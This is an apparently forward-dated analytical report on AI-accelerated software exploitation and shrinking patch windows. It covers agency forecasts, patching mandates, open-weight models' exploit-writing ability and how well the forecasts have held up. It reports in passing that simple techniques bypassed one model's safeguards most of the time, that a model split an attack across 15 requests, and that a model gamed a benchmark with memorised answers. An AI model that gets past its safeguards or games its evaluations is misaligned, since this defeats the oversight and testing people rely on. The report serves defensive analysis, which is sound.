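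The result also depends on what attackers do next. If they attack everyone at once and then stop, the share exposed at the start is the right measure. If they keep scanning for months, the more important measure is how long each machine stays open after attacks begin, and an earlier first attack adds more to that time for slow patchers. Moving the first attack from day 5 to six hours adds an average of 4.5 exposed days per machine when *h* is 30 days, and 2.7 when *h* is three. The slow organisation's exposed time rises by about 12%, while the fast one's triples.

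Real patching doesn't proceed at a steady rate either. In the first two days after the PHP patch, owners of cloud servers were fixing sites at a pace that would have covered half of them in about ten days, but over the next twelve days they slowed to a pace that would have taken more than two months to halve the remainder. In the model, every machine also gets patched eventually, whereas Qualys found 9% that showed no sign of being fixed. Adding a permanently unpatched 9% to the model hardly changes the exposure on day 5 but roughly triples it on day 90.

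Many organisations patch all their machines at once. If a company tests a patch for two weeks and installs it everywhere on day 14, none of its machines are exposed when attackers take 30 days to develop an exploit, but all of them are when attackers take five. Shortening the exploit time further, to six hours, doesn't increase the number of machines exposed.

A low exposed share can also understate an organisation's risk. With an *h* of three days, only one machine in 1,000 should be unpatched on day 30. But an organisation with 1,000 affected machines, each patched independently, would still have a 62% chance of having at least one unpatched, and an attacker may need only one. The exposed share can also overstate risk, because an exposed machine may never be attacked. Attackers ignore most flaws, and sensible administrators patch internet-facing machines first.

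### The patch wave

The NCSC's "patch wave" warning of May 2026 was about the number of patches as well as the speed of attacks. Ollie Whitehouse argued that the software industry had built up "technical debt", old weaknesses that vendors put off fixing because new features paid better. Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of 'wave of patches'* quotes him as expecting a "forced correction" once skilled people used AI to find these weaknesses quickly. Vendors would then have to release many fixes in a short time, and customers would have to install them.

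He advised organisations to start with internet-facing systems and then work inwards. He also advised them to turn on automatic updates, preferably ones that don't interrupt service, and to rank manual updates by risk. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* reports that he also warned organisations they may have to give up legacy technology they can't secure.

The number of published vulnerabilities had risen sharply by the autumn. Microsoft published about 100 vulnerability advisories a month before June, but 975 in September and 1,415 in October, according to Cisco Talos figures in Hinton's (2026) *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. The US National Vulnerability Database added more than 17,000 flaws in each of October and November, about four times the 2025 monthly average, by IPinfo's count.

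In June, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, forecast about 66,000 new flaws for all of 2026, but VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 before the year ended.

FIRST also predicted that the urgent part of the work would stay flat. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports FIRST's point that attackers use far fewer flaws than are disclosed. Teams that write software should expect roughly double the work, while teams that patch running systems should expect a steady load.

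The number of flaws that need urgent patching has grown, but much more slowly than the total. VulnCheck added 1,363 flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 884 in all of 2025. Additions to CISA's list rose by 37% over a year in which disclosures rose by 105%. Administrators also have to find the urgent flaws among all the others. When Microsoft's October release came out, attackers were known to have used only one of the 1,415 flaws in it.

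In 2026, defenders faced both more patches and faster attackers. More patches alone can increase exposure as much as faster attackers can. If a team with an *h* of three days has so many updates to handle that its *h* doubles to six, its exposure on day 5 rises from 31% to 56%, even if attackers are no faster.

Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through the old code. That would follow if the number of old flaws is limited and models have already found most of the ones they can. IBTimes Australia's *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026) argues instead that the search for flaws has no end date because each new model finds some that earlier ones missed. FIRST adds that AI assistants now write large amounts of throwaway software with its own flaws, many of which will never appear in a public database.

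### Three days instead of three weeks

Britain's Cyber Essentials certification scheme gives organisations 14 days to patch, which the Greater Birmingham Chambers of Commerce (2026) says is now a hard requirement. A company could meet that deadline for PHP2Shell and still be open to attack for eleven days after the first successful exploit with a known date.

Reuters reported in the spring that CISA might cut the patching deadline for US federal agencies from an average of three weeks to three days, according to Infosecurity Magazine. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), issued on 10 June, applies the three-day limit only to the most dangerous flaws. The deadline depends on whether the affected system faces the internet, whether the flaw is on the known-exploited list, whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack, and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control.

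Agencies must fix a flaw that meets at least three of these criteria within three days, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on 'highest risk' vulnerabilities* (2026). CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* describes the time limit for flaws that meet all four and reports that agencies must also check whether attackers have already broken in. That check matters because a patch doesn't remove an intruder.

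CISA's stated reason is that attackers' use of AI "may further narrow" the time between a patch's release and the exploitation of the flaw it fixes. This is a much weaker claim than NCSC's "almost certainly", but CISA based a legal requirement on it.

Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, welcomed the clearer rules but was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline. A legal commentary, Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the timelines "bordering on unrealistic" and notes that the guidance doesn't deal with flaws that have no patch. Morey Haber, an adviser at the security company BeyondTrust, objected to the original plan because most organisations scan for vulnerabilities once a week at best, and some only once a quarter. An organisation that scans monthly learns about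 a new flaw on its systems after two weeks on average, so it would usually miss a three-day deadline before it knew it had the flaw.

CISA's narrower version addresses part of this. Senior CISA official Chris Butera said that at one agency only 1% of vulnerabilities would fall under the three-day limit, while more than 60% could wait for the next regular update. Agencies that can't patch in time may disable the system or take it off the internet, according to iTnews' *US gov shortens cyber fix window to three days*. But the 1% comes from a single agency in June, before the monthly number of new flaws reached its autumn level, and disconnecting a system that the public depends on disrupts service for the people who use it.

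The order is also less strict about systems deep inside a network. CISA's reason, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* (2026), is that intruders there mostly use valid logins and poor configurations instead of software flaws. This fits the ARTEX cases, in which attackers largely sought passwords and keys.

Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to meet the new timelines, so it is too early to tell from their record under the order whether Beardsley was right. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, requires suppliers to adopt matching rules by the same date.

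PHP2Shell was an early test of the short deadline. CISA gave agencies until Thursday 29 October to deal with it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*). Cybernews dates the listing to 26 October, which would make the deadline exactly three days, though some other accounts date it a day later. But the patch was eight days old by the 29th, and attackers had run commands on decoy servers by the 24th. An agency that waited for the listing and then met the deadline could have been exposed to attacks for five days. A short deadline is of limited use if it starts only after CISA has confirmed an attack.

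### When a patch breaks something

Fast patching can also cause outages. On 17 November 2026, the US National Security Agency's (NSA) internal network for classified information went down. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said patches for the major vulnerabilities discovered in October had stopped some systems from coming back up, according to Mint's *NSA outage*. The agency mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance", and others told reporters that the exact cause was still unknown. The Indian Express' *US security communications network goes down, 'code orange' issued* identifies the vulnerabilities as the PHP flaws.

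If Clayton was right, the outage shows that an important patch can disrupt even a very well-funded organisation. It is weaker evidence against a three-day deadline, because the NSA's network failed nearly four weeks after the PHP release and CISA's order doesn't cover national security systems. The extra time evidently didn't prevent the failure, though a rushed installation might have gone worse.

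Nikesh Arora, head of the security company Palo Alto Networks, blamed patching and configuration changes for some of the outages at large companies that month. But timelines compiled by The Indian Express attribute one, a failure of Microsoft 365, to a hidden software defect.

Some organisations went offline in October rather than risk an attack. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* lists the Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia among them. Australia's ASD took down the website that carried its own advice on the flaws. About three weeks later there were only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some experts thought the threat had been overblown. But an administrator on 21 October couldn't have known that attackers would need days to get a working exploit, and the shutdowns may have prevented some break-ins.

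### AI-assisted repair

AI also helps vendors find and fix flaws before attackers know about them. Google fixed 433 security bugs in one Chrome update in 2026, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier, and its own staff had reported 401 of the 433, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 Firefox flaws with Mythos's help, while the previous Claude model had found 22.

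These figures are less direct evidence of repair than of discovery, because they don't show how long each fix took or whether AI wrote it. But Google and Mozilla each fixed hundreds of flaws in a single release, so the work of writing fixes evidently didn't prevent them from patching at that scale.

Small projects have far fewer people to check and test the fixes. PHP has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used file-transfer tool curl, closed its bug bounty programme in January because AI-generated reports were overwhelming his team. FIRST also considers people the bottleneck. It expected the main contest of late 2026 to be a race between AI-built exploits and AI-built patches and detection rules.

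The patch window opens only when the patch comes out, so repairing flaws faster before disclosure doesn't lengthen it. To regain time, defenders need to install patches faster. The best evidence on this is IPinfo's finding that hosting companies installed the PHP fix almost everywhere within two days. They did it by managing the software centrally for their customers, which doesn't require AI.

techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026), a trade association's summary of NCSC's Annual Review, reports the agency's view that finding and manually patching every flaw can't keep pace with AI. NCSC expects software companies to use AI to generate and test fixes. This will help, but NCSC doesn't think it will be enough, and wants technology designed so that whole classes of flaw can't occur. It still expects a divide among defenders, and now adds that those left behind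 with legacy systems will become more attractive targets.

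## The assumptions that turn evidence into a date

To forecast from tests of today's models or records of last year's exploitation that defenders will have less time to patch by 2027, an analyst has to assume that models will gain the skill, that attackers will get access to it and adopt it, that exploitation will speed up as a result, and that defenders won't keep pace. If any of these steps takes a year longer than expected, the forecast will be off by a year.

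### What the agencies state and what they leave implicit

| Step | Britain, 2025 | Five Eyes, June 2026 | Australia, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models gain the skill | Stated; further surprises "likely" | Stated, within "months" | Stated, from AISI's tests |
| It reaches attackers | Highly likely, but no lag given | Implicit | Stated; "many months" no longer a safe assumption |
| Attackers adopt it | Skilled attackers almost certain to keep experimenting | Stated as already happening | They "may" |
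| Exploitation speeds up | Almost certain, by an unstated amount | Stated, by an unstated amount | Exploits "within hours" |
| Defenders don't keep pace | An almost certain divide between systems | Implicit in the advice | True of those who don't improve |

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) uses "may" in the same sentence as "within hours", so it describes a possibility rather than a forecast. The Five Eyes agencies wrote that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors" (quoted in iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says*), but that is true only if those actors can get a capable model. Uren (2026) supplies that premise in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, writing that the agencies believe nobody can now restrict these capabilities to well-meaning users.

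The agencies give durations for hardly any of the steps. Apart from the Five Eyes' "months" for better models, their figures all concern how far open-weight models trail the frontier, such as ENISA's 9 to 12 months and Peter Haigh's 4 to 6. None of the agencies estimates how long attackers take to start using a model they can already download.

The probabilities also compound. If each of the five steps were "highly likely" (80–90%) given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be between 33% and 59%, or "unlikely" to "likely" on the British yardstick. NCSC's judgement that AI will almost certainly cut the time to exploit needs only the first four steps, but they would have to average nearly 99% to reach 95% overall. That confidence may be defensible, because any reduction would count and a state that builds its own models doesn't have to wait for the skill to spread. It would be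 much harder to defend for a large reduction across ordinary criminals.

### How soon the skill reaches attackers

ASD's April warning about "many months" drew on researchers who had reproduced many of Mythos's discovery techniques with cheap open-weight models, but ASD didn't name them. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports two such studies. The better known is by Stanislav Fort, chief scientist of AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and fix flaws.

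In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos and gave the relevant code to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight detected a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens. Results varied widely on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related system. One open model traced the full chain of errors, while another labeled the code robust.

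The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* objects that Fort told the models which code to look at and gave them hints. Mythos, by contrast, had to find the flaws in a whole codebase. A reader also pointed out that one of the small models still reported the FreeBSD flaw after it was fixed. Fort then ran six models three times each on the repaired code, and three of them wrongly called it vulnerable every time. If a model flags both versions, flagging the vulnerable one is weak evidence that it recognized the flaw, though the models also worked out roughly how much space was left in the memory buffer.

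Fort answers that good software around a model narrows the search in the same way before the model sees any code. In a reply to the essay, he also distinguishes these small experiments from AISLE's record of finding real zero-days. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort says AISLE found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning it. This is good evidence that discovery doesn't require Mythos, but weaker evidence that criminals could do it cheaply, because AISLE used a range of models, including Anthropic's, and Fort credits much of the result to the security expertise built into the system.

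The objection matters less for the patch window than for zero-days, because a published patch shows attackers where to look. But attackers still need an exploit, and Fort didn't test whether the models could build one. The models sketched some plausible ways to attack FreeBSD, but they had no tools and ran no code. Mythos got past the main obstacle by splitting the attack across 15 separate requests, which none of the models in Fort's tests proposed.

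In April, ASD had decent evidence about discovery but very little about exploits. In the summer, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep told SC Media, for *More Mythos-like models are coming*, that on generating exploits "nothing open-weight is close". Tests in July supported him. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it never got as far as running its own code, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41.

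That changed in August, when the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic tested the model on the same benchmark, it produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos. That difference is too small to rank the two models, so on this measure an open-weight model had caught up in about four months.

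Benchmarks built on public flaws can overstate the ability of a model that has seen the answers. Irregular found that memorised code had contributed to about 80% of GLM-5.3's successes at detecting flaws that testers had planted in open-source code, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In some of those runs, the memorised code only supported a finding that the model had already made.

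Two other experiments come closer to what an attacker would do after a patch. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, Lee (2026) used GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's source code but not yet shipped to users. GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six releases at about $1,000 each. Kumari also describes how Anthropic gave a smaller version of its model public information about a new Chrome flaw and another known one. The smaller model combined the two flaws into a working exploit in eight hours for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention. The humans were presumably experts, so a novice might have needed longer or failed.

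### How large the gap is

Estimates of the lag vary with the model and the test. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind in overall ability, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI later found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills matched those of a model only four months older. The table adds results from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and another Epoch AI analysis, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

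| Open-weight model | What the test measured | Months behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 | Overall ability (CAISI) | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks (AISI) | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | A 32-step network attack (AISI) | More than 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks (AISI) | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | A 32-step network attack (AISI) | Just under 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Combined cyber score (Barry) | 6–7 |
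| GLM-5.3 | Chrome exploits (Anthropic) | About 4 |

Open models lag less on short tasks than on long ones. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap more to unreliability over long operations than to a lack of knowledge. Kimi K3's results on AISI's 32-step network are consistent with this. It completed the network in July, about three months after Mythos first did, but only once in ten runs, and it reached step 17 on average. Attackers will therefore probably get an open model that can produce a single exploit sooner than one that can run a whole intrusion.

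ASD's advice not to count on "many months" looks right for exploit writing, at least since August. Four to seven months is still a real head start, but many organisations take longer than that to replace an old system. In April ASD thought the cost of running a frontier-level model might put it out of reach of most individuals. By July AISI estimated that a full run against its 32-step network would cost $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison.

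Safeguards add almost nothing to the lag. In Anthropic's own tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and has an interest in this result, but Irregular's testers met no refusals.

### Skill, motive and money

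Once attackers can get a model, how quickly they use it depends on what was holding them back. ASD's guidance for company boards emphasises skill, saying that AI significantly lowers the skill and knowledge cyber criminals need (Gliddon, 2026, *ASD issues boards with frontier AI cybersecurity guidance*). Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* makes the same case in more detail. Writing the exploit used to be the step that depended most on scarce reverse engineers, and Anthropic thinks this bottleneck "has largely fallen away". Mythos built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches, and 8 complete attack chains from 21 Windows kernel patches without access to the kernel's source code.

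The attackers the FBI observed on ARTEX servers mostly chose DeepSeek Flash, which was cheap, over the best model they could download, and went after passwords and keys. They evidently didn't need the strongest exploit writer available, which suggests that skill wasn't their main limit. Skill still matters, though. ASD noted in April that Mythos often needed extra guidance from its testers in complex networks, so an expert would get more out of it than a beginner.

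Suppose a criminal group expects to earn $30,000 from attacking a newly patched flaw, and would spend $20,000 on finding victims, negotiating ransoms and laundering the proceeds. If the exploit costs $40,000 of an expert's time, the group would lose money, so it leaves the flaw alone. If the exploit costs $1,000, the group makes $9,000. But if the group expects to earn only $15,000, it would lose money even with a free exploit. Cheaper exploits therefore make profitable only the attacks that were nearly worth doing before, which may be why attackers still ignore most flaws.

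Profit doesn't always require speed either. More than a third of affected machines can still be vulnerable four weeks after a flaw joins CISA's list, so a ransomware group with plenty of victims has little reason to be first. A spy who wants access to one network and expects it to be patched within days has a strong reason to hurry. States may also adopt AI sooner because their operations don't have to pay for themselves. The security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

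This evidence suggests that no single limit applied to all of these groups. Skill probably mattered most for hard flaws like the one in FortiOS, and money and motive for nearly everything else.

### Eightfold or sixty-fourfold

The date also depends heavily on how fast models improve. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. The table shows what different doubling times imply over 24 months, and what attackers would have by then if they were six months behind.

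| Doubling time | Growth over 24 months | Same, with a six-month lag | Time to grow 16-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 months | 8-fold | 4.8-fold | 32 months |
| 4.7 months | 34-fold | 14-fold | 19 months |
| 4 months | 64-fold | 23-fold | 16 months |

Suppose that a type of attack needs models 16 times as capable, on this measure, as those of January 2026. Under the November estimate, models would reach that level in September 2028, after the end of NCSC's "to 2027" forecast, but under the February estimate they would reach it in July 2027, within the forecast period. Three months of new data would therefore move the date by more than a year. Assuming a seven-month diffusion lag instead of a four-month one would move it by only three months.

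None of this means that attackers will exploit flaws 8 or 64 times faster. Task length measures difficulty, not speed, and even a real speed-up in exploit writing would leave the other steps. Suppose an attacker takes ten days from disclosure to attack, six of them writing the exploit and four learning about the flaw, finding victims and getting the exploit to them. If AI makes the writing *k* times faster, the total in days is

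4 + 6/*k*

That comes to 4.75 days when *k* is 8 and about 4.1 when *k* is 64. These timelines differ by only about 16 hours, even though the two growth rates looked very different in the table. To get much below four days, attackers would also have to speed up the other steps, and tools like ARTEX already help with finding victims.

For any single flaw, AI cuts the attack time mostly in one step, when a model becomes able to write the exploit. Before then, it saves the attacker little time, and once a model can write the exploit in an hour, the next doubling in capability hardly matters. The average attack time falls as models become able to exploit harder flaws, so it depends on how many of those flaws attackers want to use.

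Exploit times could also fall without any attacker getting faster, because they are measured to the first attack. If ten groups each take 60 days on average, independently and with the same chance of attacking on any given day, the first attack comes after about six days on average, and with twenty groups it comes after about three. The effect would be smaller in practice because real groups copy each other and watch the same announcements, but more groups adopting AI could still shorten the recorded interval as much as better models do.

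### The case for slower change

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued for slower change in early October and re-examined his argument at the end of the month in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He had argued that GLM-5.3 reached the level of Mythos and that more than a month later there was little public evidence that much had changed. He thought that even if Mythos itself had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", and that incidents would have accelerated without a step change.

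His reason is that an attacker needs several things to go right. The Firefox exploit works only on someone who visits a website the attacker has set up, so finding the exploit is one stage of many. He also expects institutions to adapt. Software companies will have to change how they work, at considerable expense, and people are good at "muddling through".

By 30 October, a run of critical disclosures that included PHP2Shell had earned the name "Black October", and he wrote that he was nervous about his position and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. I don't think that month refutes him, since researchers did the known AI work on PHP2Shell. But a month or two without visible disaster wasn't strong evidence for him either, because attackers may take longer than that to adopt a new model. He was also mostly arguing about harm, and the time to exploit could fall from five days to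 two without causing harm that the public would notice.

### The case for faster change

Anthropic and others who expect faster change think the difficulty of writing exploits was the main thing protecting people who hadn't yet patched. When Anthropic announced Mythos, it warned that such capabilities would soon spread and that the fallout "could be severe". It restricted access to give defenders a head start. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, but also that openly available models of this kind "have now arrived". Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster".

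They can also argue that standard tests hid how much had changed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that Mythos and GPT-5.5 looked similar at first because scores on many of the benchmarks used to compare them were already near the maximum. Newer, harder tests showed that Mythos was much better at writing exploits. An analyst who relied on the older tests would have put the date too late.

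Wiblin's prediction looks too strong so far, because a comparable model has been free to download since the summer. Anthropic's narrower claim about the patch gap holds up better, because Lee's experiment supports it with a model anyone can run. The experiment also bears on Lambert's point about institutions. Firefox users, however diligent, can't install a fix until Mozilla releases it, so how soon they can patch those flaws depends on how long Mozilla waits between publishing a fix and releasing it.

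## How the projections have held up

None of the agencies' AI forecasts has clearly failed so far, but several are so vague that they could hardly fail, and most of the others run until 2027 or 2028.

The agencies rarely defined what would make a forecast true, so the verdicts in the table's fourth column are judgments made after the fact. A stricter reader would change some of them.

| Judgement | Probability | Horizon | What would count as true | What has happened | Verdict |
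| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain 2024: AI increases the volume and impact of attacks | 95% or more | January 2026 | More attacks, and worse ones, than without AI | AI-run campaigns in 2025; size of the effect unknown | Borne out if any increase counts, otherwise not checkable |
| Britain 2024: more advanced uses of AI before 2025 | 25–35% | End of 2024 | An advanced operation that depends on AI | First well-documented campaign announced in November 2025 | Borne out (it didn't happen), on public evidence |
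| Britain 2025: technical surprise | 55–75% | None given | Progress that catches experts out | Models beat AISI's trends and one of its predictions | Borne out |
| Britain 2025: AI cuts the time to exploit further | 95% or more | 2027 | A shorter time than without AI | Several measures fell; cause unclear | Fall borne out, AI's part still open |
| Britain 2025: fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | 25–35% | 2027 | A real attack on a defended target with nobody steering it | Close to it in tests, but people involved in the documented attacks | Still open |
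| Britain 2025: AI improves existing methods instead of creating new ones | 80–90% | 2027 | No new class of attack from attackers' use of AI | NCSC has observed none | Borne out so far |
| Britain 2025: more groups get AI-enabled intrusion tools | 80–90% | None given | Tools reach groups that lacked them | ARTEX, free at first and then also sold | Borne out |
| Britain 2025: critical systems more vulnerable if defences lag | 40% to just under 50% | 2027 | A measured rise in vulnerability, and proof of a lag | No agreed measure of either | Not checkable |
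| Five Eyes 2026: "months" | None | Months | Models exceed the industry's expectations | Two models solved a network that AISI expected to outlast 2026 | Borne out for capability, not checkable for harm |
| Britain 2026: AI used against known flaws in critical infrastructure's legacy technology | 55–75% or 80–90% | 2028 | A confirmed case | Less than six months since the forecast | Still open |
| Britain 2026: AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British infrastructure | 80–90% | 2028 | A confirmed case | One month since the forecast | Still open |
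| Britain 2026: Russia and China use AI routinely | 55–75% or 80–90% | 2028 | Unclear, as "routinely" has no threshold | Both already use AI in operations | Still open |

### More attacks with greater impact

Only the two 2024 forecasts in the table cover periods that have ended. The more prominent was NCSC's judgement that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over two years.

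Within the year, NCSC was treating its January forecast as fulfilled. NCSC's *Risk facing UK widely underestimated*, a press release for Richard Horne's first major speech as chief executive, describes criminals as already using AI to increase the volume and "heighten the impact" of attacks, which nearly repeats the forecast word for word. A foreword to NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* makes the same claim and adds that the cost is huge. Both passages restate the forecast in the present tense without testing it.

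The forecast was right if it is read as predicting only "some increase". The attackers whom Anthropic caught using Claude in 2025 would probably have reached fewer organisations without AI, and one such campaign is enough to meet that standard. But it doesn't show whether British organisations were noticeably worse off by January 2026, which is presumably what most readers of the forecast wanted to know.

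The judgement that more advanced uses of AI were unlikely before 2025 was riskier, because one public case would have counted against it. The judgement held, but it covered only eleven months, and a state that used AI in an advanced operation in 2024 would have kept it secret. The NCSC may know of such a case from classified sources.

### NCSC's incident counts

In 2024 NCSC wrote that a rise in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would show that attackers had harnessed AI. Its incident counts provide a rough check. Each year in the table runs from September to August.

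| Year to August | Reports received | Incidents needing NCSC's support | Nationally significant | Highly significant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | – | – | – | 1 |
| 2023 | – | – | – | 4 |
| 2024 | – | – | 89 | 12 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 | 18 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 | – |

Most of the 2025 figures and the previous year's figure of 89 come from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025). The 2026 figures come from ITPro, and the last column comes from a forum post, Advania's *NCSC Annual Review 2025* (2025).

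The number of nationally significant incidents more than doubled in the year to August 2025, then fell by 61% the next year. Mythos, ARTEX and the first open-weight model that could match Mythos at writing exploits all appeared in the second year, when the count fell. AI was therefore not the main cause of these changes, and the count is a poor measure of attackers' success with it.

The fall from 204 to 80 may reflect a change in definition rather than fewer attacks. POST (2026), the office that briefs the UK Parliament on science, gives a definition alongside the 2025 figures. It counts an incident as nationally significant if it falls into one of the top three categories of NCSC's severity model ("national cyber emergency", "highly significant incident" and "significant incident"). ITPro's article and techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* both give the figure of 80 for 2026, but neither mentions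 a new definition or explains the drop. The two years shouldn't be compared until NCSC clarifies whether the definition changed.

NCSC may have become more selective. It received 6% more reports in 2026 but supported 21% fewer incidents. The share of reports that needed its support fell from 25% to 18%, and the share of supported incidents that it called nationally significant fell from 48% to 24%. Stricter criteria for both support and national significance would produce this pattern, but so would a year of milder attacks.

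Horne's remark in April 2026 that the agency was handling about four nationally significant incidents a week is another hint. That rate matches the previous year's 204 incidents, or 3.9 a week, and Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week* used it for that year. The 80 incidents of 2026 come to only 1.5 a week, so Horne may have been quoting the old rate. If he was describing the current one, the agency must have regraded some incidents later or graded them differently in the final count.

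Even with a fixed definition, the incident counts would vary for reasons unrelated to AI. CPO Magazine reports that three vulnerabilities, in products from Ivanti, Fortinet and Microsoft, accounted for 29 of the incidents NCSC handled in 2025. That is about 7% of the total. In a year when nobody found a comparable flaw in such widely used products, the count would be lower even if attackers were just as skilled.

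The counts also depend on victims reporting attacks. The Scottish Government's *Scottish Cyber Activity Report 2026* (2026) says that under-reporting still limits the collective response to attacks. But enrolment in Early Warning, NCSC's service for telling organisations about signs of an attack on their networks, rose by 52% in the latest year, according to techUK. More victims should therefore have known they had something to report, which makes it harder to attribute the fall in supported incidents to victims being unaware of attacks.

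The best apparent support for the 2024 forecast is weak. The count of highly significant incidents, the second-highest category, rose every year until 2025, but it had already quadrupled by August 2023, before NCSC made the forecast. Extending that trend would have predicted the right direction without any knowledge of AI. The numbers are also so small that the rise from 12 to 18 could easily be chance.

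### Exploit times since May 2025

The NCSC forecast in 2025 that AI would almost certainly further reduce the time to exploit. Mandiant's average, the German average and VulnCheck's median have all fallen since, although VulnCheck's count of flaws exploited within a month of publication hardly changed.

The direction was right, but none of these series can isolate AI's effect, so the verdict could stay half open even after 2027.

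A forecast can be scored only if it specifies a data series, a value and a date. For example, NCSC could have given a probability that the median time on VulnCheck's list would be under 60 days in the first half of 2027. That forecast wouldn't isolate AI's contribution, but it could turn out wrong, and readers would learn how large a change the analysts expected.

The same passage forecasts more attacks on systems that lack security fixes. The Annual Review for 2026 is consistent with that forecast. According to techUK, even state-linked intrusions often used vulnerabilities that had a patch available but not yet installed. That finding includes no comparison with earlier years, so it can't show an increase.

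### Full automation, with a worked score

The judgement that fully automated attacks were unlikely is the most informative one to score, because it could prove right or wrong. NCSC wrote that the "development" of fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks was unlikely in the period to 2027, so the score depends on what counts as development. If a laboratory demonstration counts, the event has very nearly happened. In April 2026, AISI judged that Mythos could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself, as quoted by POST. Seven months later, GPT-6.2 Astra took over the hardened Zero Energy network, though no human defenders opposed it.

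If only real attacks count, the documented campaigns do not qualify, because people still chose the targets or made the critical decisions. NCSC's next sentence, that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop", suggests that it had real operations in mind. That claim has held up less well than the forecast, because although attackers have kept people involved, the tests make it doubtful that they still need to in every case.

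A common way to score a probability forecast is the squared error, also called the Brier score:

(*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. "Unlikely" covers 25% to 35%, so the midpoint, 30%, is a reasonable value for *p*.

| Forecast | Score if the attack happens | Score if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
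| 5% ("remote chance") | 0.90 | 0.0025 |
| 30% ("unlikely") | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% ("likely") | 0.16 | 0.36 |

NCSC will score 0.49 if a fully automated advanced attack occurs by the end of 2027 and 0.09 if it doesn't. Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25, which is better than 0.49 but much worse than 0.09. NCSC's scores here use 30% from within its range, and other choices would change them slightly. Using 25% would give 0.56 or 0.06, and 35% would give 0.42 or 0.12.

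Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. If the real chance of an event is *q*, the average score for a forecast of *p* is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The second term is zero only when *p* equals *q*. If the real chance is 30%, a forecaster who says 30% can expect a score of 0.21. A forecaster who says 5% to sound confident can expect 0.27, and one who says 60% to be safe can expect 0.30.

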